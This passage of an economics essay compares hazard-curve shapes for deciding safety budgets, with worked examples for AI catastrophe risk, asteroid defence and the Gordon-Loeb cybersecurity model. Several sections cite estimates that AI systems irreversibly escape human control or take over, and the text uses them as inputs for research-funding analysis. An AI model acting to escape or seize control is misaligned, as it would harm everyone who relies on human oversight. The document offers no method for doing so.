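Trammell and Aschenbrenner have the opposite difficulty. On their curve the first dollar has only a limited return, so optimal safety spending stays at zero for as long as the hazard is rising. They concede that this fits the last century badly, since the danger and the spending have arguably risen together. Their remedy is to multiply the hazard by

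(1 − (1 − x)^ε) / x

with ε between 0.5 and 1 (a different ε from the one in Aschenbrenner's formula). The risk with no spending stays finite, but the first dollar now has an infinite return.

They point out that this change doesn't affect the long-run growth rates of risk and consumption. A very rich society in their model eventually devotes almost all its potential consumption to safety, so its path depends on the shape of the curve where x is close to zero. Today's budget depends on the shape at the other end, where little is spent on safety. With a β of 2, their ε of 0.6 and the same 1% risk, the change raises the best budget from zero to about 0.2% of income, or about $60 billion a year for the United States.

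The growth models' long-run conclusions also hold if the curve is exponential. In another variant, each unit of consumption carries a small risk of catastrophe, and society adds layers of safeguards that fail independently. The hazard then falls exponentially with the quantity of safety goods per unit of consumption. Over time, the hazard still rises at first and later falls fast enough for humanity to have a chance of surviving indefinitely. Growth economists studying long-run survival can therefore choose a hazard curve largely for convenience, but anyone setting a budget can't.

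### The shifted power law

A simple way to repair the pure power law is to add a constant, s₀, to spending before raising it to a power. Scaled so that the risk with no spending is δ₀, the curve becomes

δ(s) = δ₀ · (1 + s/s₀)^(−β)

The risk at zero spending and the return on the first dollar are now both finite. The constant s₀ sets the level of spending around which returns begin to fall off. The curve is close to an exponential when spending is far below s₀, so each equal addition to the budget removes roughly the same fraction of the remaining risk. It approaches a power law when spending is far above s₀, where it takes a doubling of the budget each time to remove roughly the same fraction.

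The exponential and the pure power law are both limits of this curve. If s₀ and β grow without bound while β/s₀ stays equal to a constant k, the formula approaches δ₀·e^(−ks). If s₀ shrinks to zero while the risk at the calibration point stays fixed, it approaches the pure power law.

To match the worked example, β must equal η·(1 + s₀/s_c). The best budget is then

s* = (s₀ + s_c) · R^(1/(1+β)) − s₀

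At today's budget, every curve in the table below has the same risk, elasticity and return on the next dollar ($12.20).

| s₀, as a share of income | Exponent β | Curvature κ at today's budget | Best budget | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure power law) | 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.12% | 0.98% |
| 0.01% | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.22% | 0.95% |
| 0.1% | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.95% | 0.78% |
| 1% | 1.01 | 0.020 | 2.51% | 0.28% |
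| 10% | 10.01 | 0.011 | 2.56% | 0.10% |
| No limit (exponential) | No limit | 0.010 | 2.51% | 0.08% |

Most of the difference in budgets arises as s₀ rises from 0.01% to 1% of income, which for the United States means from about $3 billion to $310 billion a year. The exponential and the power law therefore differ largely in how far the field could grow before good projects became scarce. Someone who thinks it could grow tenfold before that happened should already want a budget of nearly 1% of income.

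Above that range, raising s₀ hardly changes the budget but does change the remaining risk. An s₀ of 1% gives the same budget as the exponential but leaves more than three times as much risk. The budget is largest, at 2.62%, when s₀ is about 2.5%. This is slightly more than the exponential's budget because some risk remains on these curves and justifies further spending.

### Averaging over unknown effectiveness

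The shifted power law also arises from uncertainty about the rate at which spending removes risk. Suppose the true curve is exponential, e^(−ks), but nobody knows the rate k. A society that has to fix its budget in advance should plan on the average risk across the possible values of k, and an average of exponentials with different rates isn't an exponential.

Suppose k is equally likely to be 10 or 190, so its mean is 100. Spending 1% of income leaves 90% of the risk in the first case and 15% in the second, or 53% on average. Spending another 1% leaves 82% and 2%, or 42% on average. The first 1% of income removes 47% of the expected risk, but the second removes only 20% of what is left, because most of the remaining risk is in the case where k is 10 and research works badly.

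With a continuous range of possible rates, the usual choice is a gamma distribution, a flexible family for quantities that can't be negative. With shape β and rate s₀, its density is

f(k) = s₀^β · k^(β−1) · e^(−s₀k) / Γ(β)

where Γ(β) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Multiplying the density by e^(−ks) only changes s₀ to s₀ + s in the exponent, so the integral has the same form as before:

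∫ e^(−ks) f(k) dk = (s₀/(s₀ + s))^β = (1 + s/s₀)^(−β)

This is exactly the shifted power law. k has mean β/s₀ and a standard deviation of 1/√β times the mean. As β grows, the uncertainty about k disappears and the curve approaches an exponential.

Each row of the table can now be read as a belief about k. In the row where s₀ is 1% of income, the standard deviation of k is about as large as its mean, yet even with that much uncertainty the best budget is the same as the one under the exponential curve. Where s₀ is 0.01%, the standard deviation is seven times the mean. Someone with that belief thinks there is a better than 80% chance that spending all national income on safety would fail to halve the risk, and a small chance that modest sums would remove nearly all of it.

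Ordinary doubt about the effectiveness of research is therefore a weak argument for a budget as small as the pure power law's. A better argument would be that funders pick the best projects first and soon run out of them, so returns could fall steeply even if everyone knew exactly how effective each project was. The averaging argument also depends on using the gamma distribution, which gives a simple formula. Another distribution with the same mean and spread would give a somewhat different curve.

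### Problems of unknown difficulty

In 2014, the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt made a related argument about research in general. It concerns a problem that is either solved or not, when nobody knows even roughly how much money solving it will take in total. The problem might then seem as likely to need between one and two billion dollars as between two and four, or between four and eight. If so, each doubling of the budget adds the same amount to the chance of success.

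If solving the problem removes the risk, the hazard curve is logarithmic:

δ(s) = δ_c − η · δ_c · ln(s/s_c)

Under the logarithmic curve, the return on the next dollar is inversely proportional to spending, so the best budget is R times the present one. In the worked example, that is 0.122% of income, with a remaining risk of 0.975%. The matched power law gave nearly identical figures because (s/s_c)^(−η) is approximately 1 − η·ln(s/s_c) when the elasticity η is small. Jones's first-pass estimate also uses the logarithmic curve.

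The logarithmic argument doesn't in itself favour a small budget. The budget in the worked example is small mostly because the example assumes that money is unlikely to solve the problem at any level of spending. Going from 0.01% of income to all of it takes about 13 doublings. With an elasticity of 0.01, each doubling has a 0.7% chance of solving the problem, so the chance of solving it anywhere in that range is only 9%. Someone who is sure that some budget in the range would solve the problem, but has no idea which, would use an elasticity of 0.109. The best budget is then 1.32% of income, and the remaining risk is 0.47%.

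The argument also works only if people know almost nothing about how hard the problem is. If researchers think a solution most likely costs about 1% of income a year, and that much cheaper or more expensive solutions are less likely, then doublings of spending near 1% add more to the chance of success than earlier or later doublings, and the curve is S-shaped.

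## The logistic curve and safety work that pays off only past a threshold

The usual formula for an S-shaped hazard curve is the logistic curve, which the economist Kjell Hausken has also used for computer security breaches:

δ(s) = L / (1 + e^(b(s − s₀)))

Here L is the maximum risk, s₀ is the threshold budget at which risk falls to half of L, and b sets how steeply risk falls around s₀. This s₀ is unrelated to the constant in the shifted power law.

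In Cotton-Barratt's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, the source of the argument for a logarithmic curve, a problem is solved only once spending reaches some unknown amount D. If solving it removes the risk, the expected risk at a budget s is L times the probability that D is larger than s. Uncertainty about D turns the sudden drop in risk at D into a smooth curve. That curve is exactly logistic if beliefs about D follow a logistic distribution, a bell shape centred on s₀ with a standard deviation of about 1.81/b.

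### Why safety work might have a threshold

A problem with several parts can have a threshold even if work on each part has diminishing returns. *Focus on the Hardest Part First*, a post about AI alignment research, describes an agenda that fails unless A, B and C are all solved. If researchers have a 10% chance of solving each part, independently of the others, their chance of solving all three is 0.1%. It rises to 0.8% if the chance for each part is 20%, to 12.5% at 50%, and to 73% at 90%. If an exponential curve describes each part, the chance of solving all three is (1 − e^(−as))³, where s is spending and a is the rate for each part. At first this grows with the cube of spending. The economist Michael Kremer built a theory of production on the same idea in 1993, which the encyclopedia entry *O-Ring Theory* describes.

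Start-up costs have a similar effect, especially in political work. *A Theory of the Critical Mass* (Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira, 1985) gives the example of residents telephoning city hall about a pothole. In a middle-class area, the first call gives a 40% chance of a repair, the second raises it to 70%, and later calls add less and less. In a poor area with little political influence, the first 20 calls bring the chance to only 1% and the next 20 to 10%, but another 20 bring it to 90%. The same activity can therefore have diminishing returns for one group and a threshold for another, and campaigns for AI regulation could follow either pattern.

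A third reason is that half-finished safety work may not protect anyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would probably kill everybody. In an online supplement, *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, they answer no, because a carefully designed system could tolerate some error, but they still expect a partly aligned AI to be catastrophic. An AI that behaves well 95% of the time today may still cause a disaster once it is powerful enough. If they are right, a lot of safety research could be done before the risk fell much.

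Other researchers think safety work is more gradual. Ryan Greenblatt argued for this view in response to John Wentworth's post *So you want to make marginal progress*, which assumes that a research field has a hard central problem and that most work is useless unless it fits the eventual solution. Greenblatt objected that fields such as medicine and computer chess advance through many small improvements, and that in AI development these mostly multiply together. Wentworth replied that such fields had already solved their central problems. *How hard a problem is alignment*, an essay from early 2026, is closer to Greenblatt's view. It compares AI safety to air and nuclear safety, where engineers add precautions one at a time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) has no threshold. In its main scenario, a month of safety research at the usual share of computing power removes 8.3%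 of every later hazard, as on an exponential curve.

Adding precautions works only if they fail for different reasons. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. The chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one in ten if they are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the techniques add nothing. They also compare seven real techniques and tentatively conclude that many of their weaknesses are shared. If so, spending on more techniques of the same kind would achieve little until someone solved the common weakness, and the curve would have a threshold at that point.

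The threshold may also move. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) sets out a way to measure how much training data or computing power a given method needs to bring a model's rate of safety violations below a target. If that amount grows faster than the models' capability, a budget that grows only in line with capability falls increasingly short. The worked example keeps the threshold fixed for all ten years.

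### The extra parameter

The exponential and the pure power law each have two parameters, so today's risk and elasticity determine them. The logistic has three, so it needs one more value. The easiest to discuss is p, the fraction of the maximum risk that safety spending has already removed at the calibration point.

The slope of the logistic is

δ′(s) = −b · δ(s) · (1 − δ(s)/L)

The last bracket is the fraction of the maximum risk removed, which equals p at the calibration point. The elasticity there is therefore η = b·s_c·p, or

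b · s_c = η/p

For a given elasticity, a smaller p means a steeper curve. If almost all of the risk remains but more spending would measurably reduce it, the steep part of the curve must be close.

To find the best budget, let q be the fraction of the maximum risk removed there. The return on the next dollar is proportional to q(1 − q). It equals R at today's budget and must equal 1 at the best one, so

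q(1 − q) = p(1 − p)/R

This equation has two solutions, and the larger q is the one to consider. The budget follows from

s*/s_c = 1 + (p/η) · [ln(q/(1 − q)) − ln(p/(1 − p))]

Every curve in the table has the worked example's risk of 1%, elasticity of 0.01 and return of $12.20 on the next dollar. A negative curvature means the return rises as spending grows.

| Fraction already removed, p | Maximum risk L | Curvature κ at today's budget | Best budget | Remaining risk |
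|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.001% | −9.98 | 0.026% | 0.00008% |
| 1% | 1.01% | −0.98 | 0.127% | 0.0008% |
| 10% | 1.11% | −0.08 | 0.72% | 0.008% |
| 50% | 2% | 0 | 1.93% | 0.04% |
| 90% | 10% | 0.009 | 2.44% | 0.07% |
| Approaching 100% (exponential) | No limit | 0.010 | 2.51% | 0.08% |

When p is 1%, doubling today's budget raises the return on the next dollar from $12.20 to about $32. At the threshold, 0.056% of income, the next dollar returns more than $300. Raising the budget from 0.034% to 0.078% of income cuts the risk from 0.91% to 0.10%. The best budget is 0.127% of income, or about $39 billion a year for the United States. The best budget under the matched power law is nearly the same, but it leaves a risk of 0.98%, compared with almost none under the logistic curve.

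As p approaches 1, the best budget approaches the one under the exponential curve. Far past its threshold, the logistic curve is almost exponential, since each further dollar removes a nearly constant fraction of the remaining risk.

At high values of p, safety spending can't have removed most of the maximum risk. When p is 50%, the maximum risk L is 2%, but the risk with no safety spending is only 1.01%. Something else must have removed the rest, such as the ordinary engineering that companies do to make their products usable. We can more safely treat p as society's position on the curve than as a measure of what past safety budgets achieved.

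Estimates of the current position on the curve vary widely. *How hard a problem is alignment* guesses that researchers are 10% to 20% of the way to solving it. If this means that 10% to 20% of the risk has gone, the best budget is between 0.72% and 1.15% of income. But the guess is about work, and on a curve with a threshold, the share of work done can be very different from the share of risk removed. When p is 1%, today's budget is 18% of the way to the threshold. Someone who thinks that researchers have done about a fifth of the work could therefore reasonably choose either value of p, and the resulting budgets would differ by a factor of about nine.

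Some people are much more optimistic. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance of extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even with no further progress on alignment. If that whole fall were counted as risk removed, p would be about 86% and the best budget in the worked example would be 2.4%. However, Dalrymple may also have decided that AI was less dangerous in the first place, and that part of the fall would lower L instead of raising p.

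### A published model with a logistic curve

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, published a spending model that uses a logistic curve. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, ask how fast philanthropists should spend the money they have set aside for this purpose. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with broadly human-level abilities. The funders can pay for research or for influence over AI developers, and the two combine into a quantity called preparedness, S. If AGI arrives, the chance that it goes well is

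Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))

where l sets the steepness and S₀ is the preparedness that gives an even chance of success.

Users set the curve by entering its steepness and the chance of success if AGI arrived this year, which plays the same role as p. Cook and Corlouer use a 25% chance of success and a steepness of 0.20 for an easy problem, 10% and 0.10 for a medium one, and 4% and 0.05 for a hard one. Cook guessed these values rather than estimating them from data, and says he spent "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". Corlouer doesn't necessarily endorse them.

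If the worked example takes only its three starting positions from Cook and Corlouer, the best budget is 1.32% of income for the easy problem, 0.72% for the medium one and 0.37% for the hard one. The easy problem gets the largest budget because the matched curves all have the same elasticity today, so a higher p comes with a gentler slope. Cook and Corlouer instead make the easy curve the steepest.

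In the model, the S-shape affects when funders spend. Those with plenty of money spend quickly to reach the steep middle of the curve, while those with less save until they can reach it. If no amount they can afford this century would reach it, a steadier rate is better. When AGI is likely to arrive around 2030 and safety is hard, the optimal rate in the model is about 35% of the funders' capital a year this decade. If AGI is likely to come a decade or two later, the rate falls below 10%.

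These percentages are shares of a philanthropic endowment and can't be read as safety budgets. The funders maximise the chance of success and place no value on leftover money, whereas a society gives up consumption for every dollar it spends. Cook and Corlouer point out that compressing the curve, for example so that success ranges from 20% to 60% instead of 0 to 100%, wouldn't change the funders' best spending schedule. It would change a society's optimal budget, because each dollar would raise the chance of success by less.

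Their results also show that a threshold in preparedness needn't imply a threshold in spending. They vary the starting capital and report the resulting chance of success, averaged over arrival dates and discounted at 2% a year. Raising the capital from $4 million to $40 million adds 1.2 percentage points, or about 34 per billion dollars. Going from $2 billion to $4 billion adds 9.8 points, or 5 per billion, and going from $6 billion to $40 billion adds less than 1 per billion. The return per dollar falls throughout, partly because doubling a year's research spending adds only 23% to that year's growth in research. Spending therefore has diminishing returns even before the S-shaped curve is applied. Uncertainty about the arrival date probably smooths the result further. Arguing that alignment has a threshold is therefore not enough to justify a logistic curve for the budget.

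### When the return on the next dollar misleads

If the curve is logistic in money, R can indicate the wrong direction for changing the budget. Suppose the elasticity at today's budget is only 0.0005, with the other inputs unchanged. R is then 0.61, so the next dollar buys 61 cents' worth of safety. With diminishing returns, society would be spending too much. The best budget is zero under the matched exponential and 0.0061% of income under the matched power law, about two fifths less than today.

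Now suppose the curve is logistic and safety spending has removed only 0.05% of the maximum risk. The total cost in the table is still s + B·δ(s).

| Budget, as a share of income | Risk | Return on the next dollar | Total cost, as a share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0003% | $0.22 | 12.204% |
| 0.01% (today) | 1% | $0.61 | 12.210% |
| 0.015% | 0.9997% | $1.00 | 12.211% |
| 0.05% | 0.97% | $32 | 11.93% |
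| 0.086% (the threshold) | 0.50% | $305 | 6.19% |
| 0.157% | 0.0008% | $1.00 | 0.17% |

The best budget is 0.157% of income, nearly 16 times today's. It would cost the United States about $49 billion a year and remove almost all of the risk. But a cautious government that raised its budget by half would get back only about 79 cents per extra dollar. It might reasonably conclude that more spending was a waste, especially since cutting the budget to zero would save slightly more than it lost.

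The first-order condition for the best budget holds at both 0.015% and 0.157%, because total cost is flat at a maximum as well as at a minimum. Checking whether returns are rising or falling rules out 0.015%, where total cost is highest. *Optimal Growth with a Convex-Concave Production Function* (Skiba, 1978) studies the same problem in economies where the returns to capital first rise and then fall. *One-Sector Nonclassical Optimal Growth* (Amir, Mirman and Perkins, 1991) adds a second-order condition for such economies.

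Even a budget that passes both tests may be worse than spending nothing. If p is 16% in the same example, the curve is much more gradual, and the total cost reaches a local minimum of 12.4% of income at a budget of 7.6%. With a budget of zero, the total cost is 12.2%. Spending the 7.6% would remove about 61% of the risk, but that reduction is worth less than the money spent. With an S-shaped curve, an economist therefore has to compare the total cost of every candidate budget, including zero.

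### How well one must know the threshold

The local test fails in this example because the curve implies that we know a lot about where the threshold is. If the curve represents uncertainty about the cost of a solution, it implies a more than 99% chance that the cost is in the tenfold range between 0.02% and 0.2% of income. The curve with a p of 1% in the earlier table puts that chance at 97%. Cotton-Barratt's rough criterion, for the problems he had in mind, was that people shouldn't give any tenfold range of costs more than a 30% chance.

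Such wide uncertainty can be represented by a bell shape on a logarithmic scale. Using a logistic distribution for the logarithm of the cost gives

δ(s) = L / (1 + (s/m)^c)

where m is the median cost and a larger c means less uncertainty. This curve is S-shaped only if c is above 1, which requires giving more than a 52% chance to a single tenfold range. At Cotton-Barratt's 30%, c is about 0.54, returns diminish from the first dollar, and an R below 1 is once again a good reason to cut spending. Fitted to the worked example, with its original elasticity of 0.01, this curve gives a best budget of about 1.0% of income and leaves a risk of 0.83%.

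Cotton-Barratt noted an exception for tasks whose cost is partly predictable, even when the rest is unknown. For example, if every solution requires a secure computing facility that costs a known amount, nobody should expect success below that amount. Returns would be close to zero up to that point and could be high just beyond it, so a low return on an extra dollar today would be weak evidence about the best budget.

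## Curves fitted to a judgement about a large change

The worked example fits its curves to an elasticity at today's budget, the tiny effect of spending one percent more on safety. Nobody could observe a change that small, and few people have an opinion about it. Many do have an opinion about what a very large effort would achieve, so some economists fit the curve to that instead. Jones, for example, supposes that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the reducible risk. A judgement like this fixes the curve at a point far from today's budget.

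### From a 12-month pause to a rate of learning

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, fits the curve to a judgement about a large change in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* and *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). Both papers model the period between an AI that fully automates coding and one that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance that humans irreversibly lose control of AI. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing at its usual pace, would lower the chance to 40%.

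In the model, the hazard rate in any month is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) · Ḟ] · e^(−S)

Here F is the capability of the best model and Ḟ is the speed at which it improves. h gives the danger of running a model of that capability for a month, and k gives the danger of each further step in capability. S is the stock of safety knowledge, in units chosen so that adding 0.69 halves every later hazard. Research at the usual pace adds σ to S each month, and the pause determines σ.

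A 75% chance of catastrophe is a cumulative hazard of 1.386, and a 40% chance is 0.511. The probability falls by less than half, but the hazard has to fall by 63%. The pause itself adds 0.018, because the first model is already slightly dangerous while everyone waits. That leaves 0.493 for the takeoff that follows:

1.386 · e^(−12σ) = 0.493

The solution is σ = 0.086, so a month of research removes 8.3% of all later hazard, and about eight months halve it.

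This rate is only as reliable as the two percentages behind it, which come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals published in August 2026. The group offers them "for the sake of example", as figures that imaginary risk assessors might give, and says it is highly uncertain how hard alignment is. The 40% applies to a system in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, rather than to a pause. Companies in that system would slow down, but they would also have reasons to choose safer designs, monitor their models more closely and withdraw any that misbehaved.

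Gan attributes the whole reduction to 12 months of research, and describes this as a modelling assumption. If research alone would have lowered the risk only to 50%, with the other measures accounting for the rest, a month of research would remove 5.8% of later hazard instead of 8.3%. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* states that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard, so there is no data for choosing between these rates. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that today's models have made such research far more productive. Gan regards this as grounds for optimism but not as a number a regulator could use.

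### Which results depend on the judgement

Gan asks whether a company should get the computing power for extra safety research by serving its customers less or by slowing its work on new capabilities. Slowing capability work also delays the day when it ends and frees computing power for customers, so the answer depends on the share of the company's computing power that customers could use after that. The company loses less by cutting service to customers if that share is above 63.5%, and by slowing capability work if it is below.

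The threshold hardly changes when Gan changes the judgements behind the curve. The table shows how the threshold and the risk change when the company raises the safety share of its computing power from 5% to 14.8%, taking the extra from its customers.

| Risk at full speed | Risk after the pause | Later hazard removed by a month of research | Funding threshold | Risk with the larger safety share | Reduction in risk, in percentage points |
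|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 30% | 11.0% | 64.5% | 51.7% | 23.3 |
| 75% | 40% | 8.3% | 63.5% | 57.7% | 17.3 |
| 75% | 50% | 5.8% | 62.0% | 62.9% | 12.1 |
| 25% | 10% | 8.3% | 63.5% | 16.3% | 8.7 |
| 5% | 1.9% | 8.3% | 63.5% | 3.1% | 1.9 |

Gan also varies how much of the hazard comes from running models and how much from improving them, and how late in the takeoff the hazard arrives. The threshold stays between 61.8% and 65.3% throughout because it compares two ways of achieving the same safety. If research is twice as productive, or the danger twice as great, both become more valuable together, so their ranking barely changes.

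A safety budget compares safety with everything else that money can buy, so nothing cancels out. The budget depends on the last column, where the same policy removes 12 times as much risk in the top row as in the bottom one. Gan's results are therefore robust for the question he asks, but someone choosing a total budget can take little reassurance from them.

The bounds in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* show a similar pattern. In that paper, a regulator promises that the monthly hazard will never exceed a ceiling and that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late. No policy can keep both promises if research is less than 0.57 times as productive as the fitted rate. A policy that devotes the first year entirely to safety research and then resumes development can keep both if research is at least 0.69 times as productive as that rate. Both thresholds are the same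 whether the risk at full speed is 75%, 25%, 10% or 5%, because the ceiling falls in line with the hazard.

Changing the assumptions about how safety knowledge works does move the two bounds. If only half of what researchers learn from early models still applies to the strongest ones, the bounds become 0.49 and 1.07, and the policy fails even at the fitted rate. If research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff, they become 0.22 and 0.64.

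Whether a policy raises or lowers the risk can depend on which judgement an economist keeps. Suppose research is half as productive as the fitted rate. If the models are as dangerous as before, the risk at full speed rises from 75% to 93.5%, and enforcing the ceiling lowers it to 88.1%. But an economist who keeps the 75% estimate has to conclude that the models were less dangerous than assumed, and in that case the same ceiling raises the risk from 75% to 81.6%. The ceiling slows development so much that people spend many more months exposed to dangerous models, and the weaker research does too little to protect them during that time.

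Gan repeats the second kind of comparison for ten versions of the safety technology, adjusting each policy to delay development by a year. Setting minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research lowers the risk in all ten versions, by 15 to 71 percentage points. The ceiling lowers it by 74 points in one version and raises it by 24 in another.

### What the pause leaves open

The pause changes how long researchers work but not how much computing power they have, so Gan has to assume the effect of spending more separately. In the baseline, half of all safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, since a company learns something by watching its models in use. The other half grows with the square root of the share of computing power devoted to safety. Doubling that share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by about a fifth, and raising it to 100% makes learning only 2.7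 times as fast as at 5%.

Gan's equations imply that the elasticity of risk with respect to safety computing power is about 0.16 at full speed, 16 times the figure in the worked example. If nine tenths of learning needed no computing power, the elasticity would be about 0.03. The model would still reproduce the 75% and the 40% exactly, because the safety share stays at 5% during the pause. But raising that share to 14.8% would lower the risk only to about 72%, compared with 58% in the baseline.

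These assumptions also change whether the computing power for safety should come from capability research or from customers. When nine tenths of learning needs no computing power, Gan finds a funding threshold of 116%, so the company should slow capability research however much computing power its customers could use. If returns to safety computing power diminish more sharply, the threshold rises to 95%. Gan points out that matching the 40% doesn't validate his assumed returns to safety computing power.

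### The price of a life saved from asteroids

Chevalier has a better distant anchor for asteroid defence, because the money has been spent and the technology has worked in a test. In 2022 NASA's DART spacecraft struck a harmless asteroid and changed its path. By her rough count, the United States spent less than $2 billion on planetary defence from 2015 to 2024 and about $300 million in 2025. She rounds the total up generously to $3 billion.

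The risk comes from astronomers' estimates. An asteroid that could end civilisation arrives about once in 700,000 years. One that could destroy a city or a region arrives about once in 20,000 years and has a 2% chance of hitting the United States. Together they give a yearly risk of about 2.4 in a million. Chevalier guesses that the programme has permanently halved this risk, so she uses a reduction of 12 in a million over ten years.

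Chevalier's figure of about $0.75 million per life ($0.74 million before rounding) is an average, and equals the cost of saving the last life only if returns are constant. The table keeps her $3 billion and halved risk but changes the curve between them.

| Curve | Cost per life saved by the first dollar | Cost per life saved by the last dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | $0.74 million | $0.74 million |
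| Exponential | $0.53 million | $1.06 million |
| Shifted power law, exponent 1 | $0.37 million | $1.47 million |
| Shifted power law, exponent 0.1 | $3,600 | $7.4 million |

In the last row, the government has already reached almost exactly the $7.5 million that Jones's model assigns to a life. Chevalier concludes that the country probably spends too little on asteroids, even after allowing for diminishing returns. Her conclusion holds if the relation is mildly curved, but if it is sharply curved, current spending looks about right.

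The last row implies that the first few million dollars achieved a large part of the risk reduction. This could be true for asteroids, because cheap telescope surveys can show that most large asteroids pose no threat, while deflecting one takes an expensive spacecraft. But a spacecraft is useless until it is finished, so the curve could also be S-shaped. If its steepest part were near $3 billion, the last dollar would have bought more safety than the average dollar, and the implied value of a life would be below $0.74 million.

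The figures also depend on the time horizon. Chevalier treats the halving as permanent but counts only ten years of benefits. Counting 20 years would halve every figure in the table, ignoring discounting and upkeep.

### The same problem with a year's GDP

Jones's judgement has the same weakness. Many curves besides his exponential remove half of the reducible risk at a budget of 10% of income, which adds up to a year's GDP over ten years. For the shifted power law, the condition is

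(1 + 0.1/s₀)^(−β) = 0.5

With an exponent β of 1, s₀ is 10% of income. With an exponent of 0.1, it is about 0.01%, because 1 + 0.1/s₀ has to equal 2¹⁰. The slope at zero spending, β/s₀, is 10 in the first case and about 1,000 in the second, compared with 6.9 on Jones's exponential.

The next table adds a logistic curve with its threshold at 10% of income. The best budgets are calculated using Jones's baseline risk of 1%, half of it reducible, and all ten years of costs.

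| Curve | Slope at zero spending | Reducible risk removed by a budget of 0.01% of income | Return on the first dollar | Best budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.15 | 0.0015% | $0.01 | 0 |
| Exponential | 6.9 | 0.07% | $0.42 | 0 |
| Shifted power law, exponent 1 | 10 | 0.10% | $0.61 | 0 |
| Shifted power law, exponent 0.1 | 1,023 | 6.8% | $62 | 0.41% |

All four curves give the same effect for spending a year's GDP, but the return on the first dollar ranges from one cent to $62. The best budget on the last curve is 0.41% of income, or about $127 billion a year for the United States. The finding that Jones's baseline justifies no spending once the model counts every year of costs therefore depends on his exponential curve. Someone could accept all of his inputs, including the judgement about a year's GDP, and still support a large safety budget.

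Fitting the curves to a judgement about a small change has the opposite problem, because it leaves the effect of a large change unsettled. The curves in the worked example give the same risk reduction for the next dollar but very different reductions for a year's GDP. The exponential with no floor implies that spending a year's GDP would remove more than 99.99% of today's risk, while the pure power law implies that it would remove 6.7%.

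### Using both anchors

One remedy is to ask for judgements about both a small change and a large one. Suppose an economist accepts the worked example's elasticity of 0.01 at today's budget and also believes that a budget of 10% of income would halve today's 1% risk. An exponential can fit both judgements if half of today's risk is irreducible. A shifted power law can also fit both, with s₀ at 0.16% of income and an exponent of 0.17. A third candidate is the curve for a problem of unknown cost, where the logarithm of the cost follows a logistic distribution.

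| Curve through both anchors | Best budget | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential with a floor | 1.26% | 0.54% |
| Shifted power law | 1.28% | 0.70% |
| Unknown cost on a logarithmic scale | 1.34% | 0.77% |
| Logistic with a floor, 1% of the reducible risk already removed | 0.07% | 0.50% |

The first three budgets are within 7% of one another, whereas the exponential and the power law fitted to the near anchor alone differed by a factor of 21. The agreement is partly luck, because other curves with diminishing returns that fit both anchors give best budgets anywhere from 0.01% to about 6.1% of income. The anchors still allow nearly all the benefit to come from the first spending or to arrive at a steady rate as spending rises. The logistic in the last row has a low threshold, and its best budget is about a twentieth of the others.

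Judgements at several levels of effort would narrow the range further. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, puts the chance of an AI takeover at 7% under the most favourable of five plans and at 75% under the least favourable, in which almost nobody works on the problem. That is a 19-fold difference in cumulative hazard. At Gan's fitted rate, a reduction that large would take almost three years of research at the usual pace.

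The plans differ in how much support safety work gets from companies and governments, and Greenblatt doesn't say what each would cost. If he did, the plans would supply several points on a hazard curve. But all the points would be one person's judgements, so if he is too hopeful about safety research in general, they would all be wrong in the same direction.

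## Cybersecurity budgets and the 37 percent rule

A company deciding how much to spend on computer security has the same budget problem on a smaller scale. It needs to know how quickly the chance of a breach falls as spending rises, and economists have disagreed about the shape of that curve for more than twenty years. The debate began with the rule that a firm should never spend more than about 37% of the loss it expects from breaches. This rule holds for two common families of curves.

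### The Gordon-Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, consider a firm protecting one set of data, such as a customer list. The potential loss is L, which already allows for the chance that nobody attacks. With no further spending, an attack succeeds with probability v, the vulnerability. Spending z lowers that probability to S(z, v), so the firm wants to minimise

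z + L · S(z, v)

This is the same sum as in the AI budget problem, with L in place of B, except that z excludes what the firm already spends on security.

Gordon and Loeb assume diminishing returns, and that enough spending can bring the risk as close to zero as the firm likes. They work with two families of curves:

S = v / (αz + 1)^β, with β at least 1

S = v^(αz + 1)

The first is the shifted power law with s₀ = 1/α. The second can be rewritten as an exponential, v·e^(−kz), with k = α·ln(1/v).

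The families can imply opposite choices about what to protect. In one of Gordon and Loeb's examples, L is $400,000 and α is 0.00001. Under the second family, the firm should spend nothing on data with a vulnerability below roughly 10% or above roughly 70%. Under the first family with β equal to 1, it should spend about $90,000 on data with a vulnerability of 90%. Highly vulnerable data is very expensive to protect under the second family because k shrinks to zero as v approaches 1.

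### Where the 37% comes from

Let E = vL be the expected loss with no new spending. On an exponential, the first dollar returns R = k·E, and the same steps as for the matched exponential give a best budget of ln(R)/k. As a share of the expected loss, this is

z*/E = ln(R)/R

The derivative of this ratio is (1 − ln R)/R², so the ratio peaks when R equals e, or about 2.72. Its maximum is 1/e, or 36.8%. A firm with this value of R and an expected loss of $1 million would spend $368,000 and cut the risk to 37% of its starting level.

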